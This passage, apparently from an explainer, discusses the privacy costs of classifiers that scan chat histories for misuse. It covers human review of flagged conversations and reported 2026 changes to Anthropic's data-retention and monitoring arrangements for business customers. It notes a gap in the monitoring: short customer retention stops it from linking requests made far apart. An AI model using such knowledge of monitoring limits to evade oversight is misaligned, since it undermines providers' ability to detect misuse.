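A classifier can read the history during a conversation without adding much to what a company stores, because the chat application usually has the text already. The privacy risk grows when the company keeps text it would otherwise delete, shows it to human reviewers, or carries information from one conversation into another. A stored score reveals little, but a stored vector or safety summary can reveal what someone was discussing.

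Human review of flagged conversations mostly exposes the conversations of harmless users. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers who read everything flagged by Zscaler's hierarchical transformer would see about 30 harmless conversations for each harmful one. A second classifier could filter out some of the harmless ones before a person reads anything.

Anthropic made this trade for its most capable models in June 2026, when it required prompts and replies to be stored for at least 30 days, even for business customers whose earlier agreements said it would keep nothing. An AWS announcement quoted by Hacker Neus says the purpose is to find misuse that a single exchange doesn't reveal. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* adds that Anthropic logs human access to the data, doesn't train on it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

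Anthropic also cited the theft of customers' login details, which it found hard to detect without monitoring traffic, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. A thief using a stolen account may look like an ordinary customer in any one conversation.

After objections from business customers, Anthropic announced a different arrangement in September 2026. The Stack reports that customers will be able to keep the data in their own cloud storage and set their own retention rules, while Anthropic's systems monitor it for misuse. If a customer deletes its records after a week, the monitoring can't connect requests made more than a week apart. Anthropic plans to introduce the new arrangement in phases, and in the meantime eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without any stored data.
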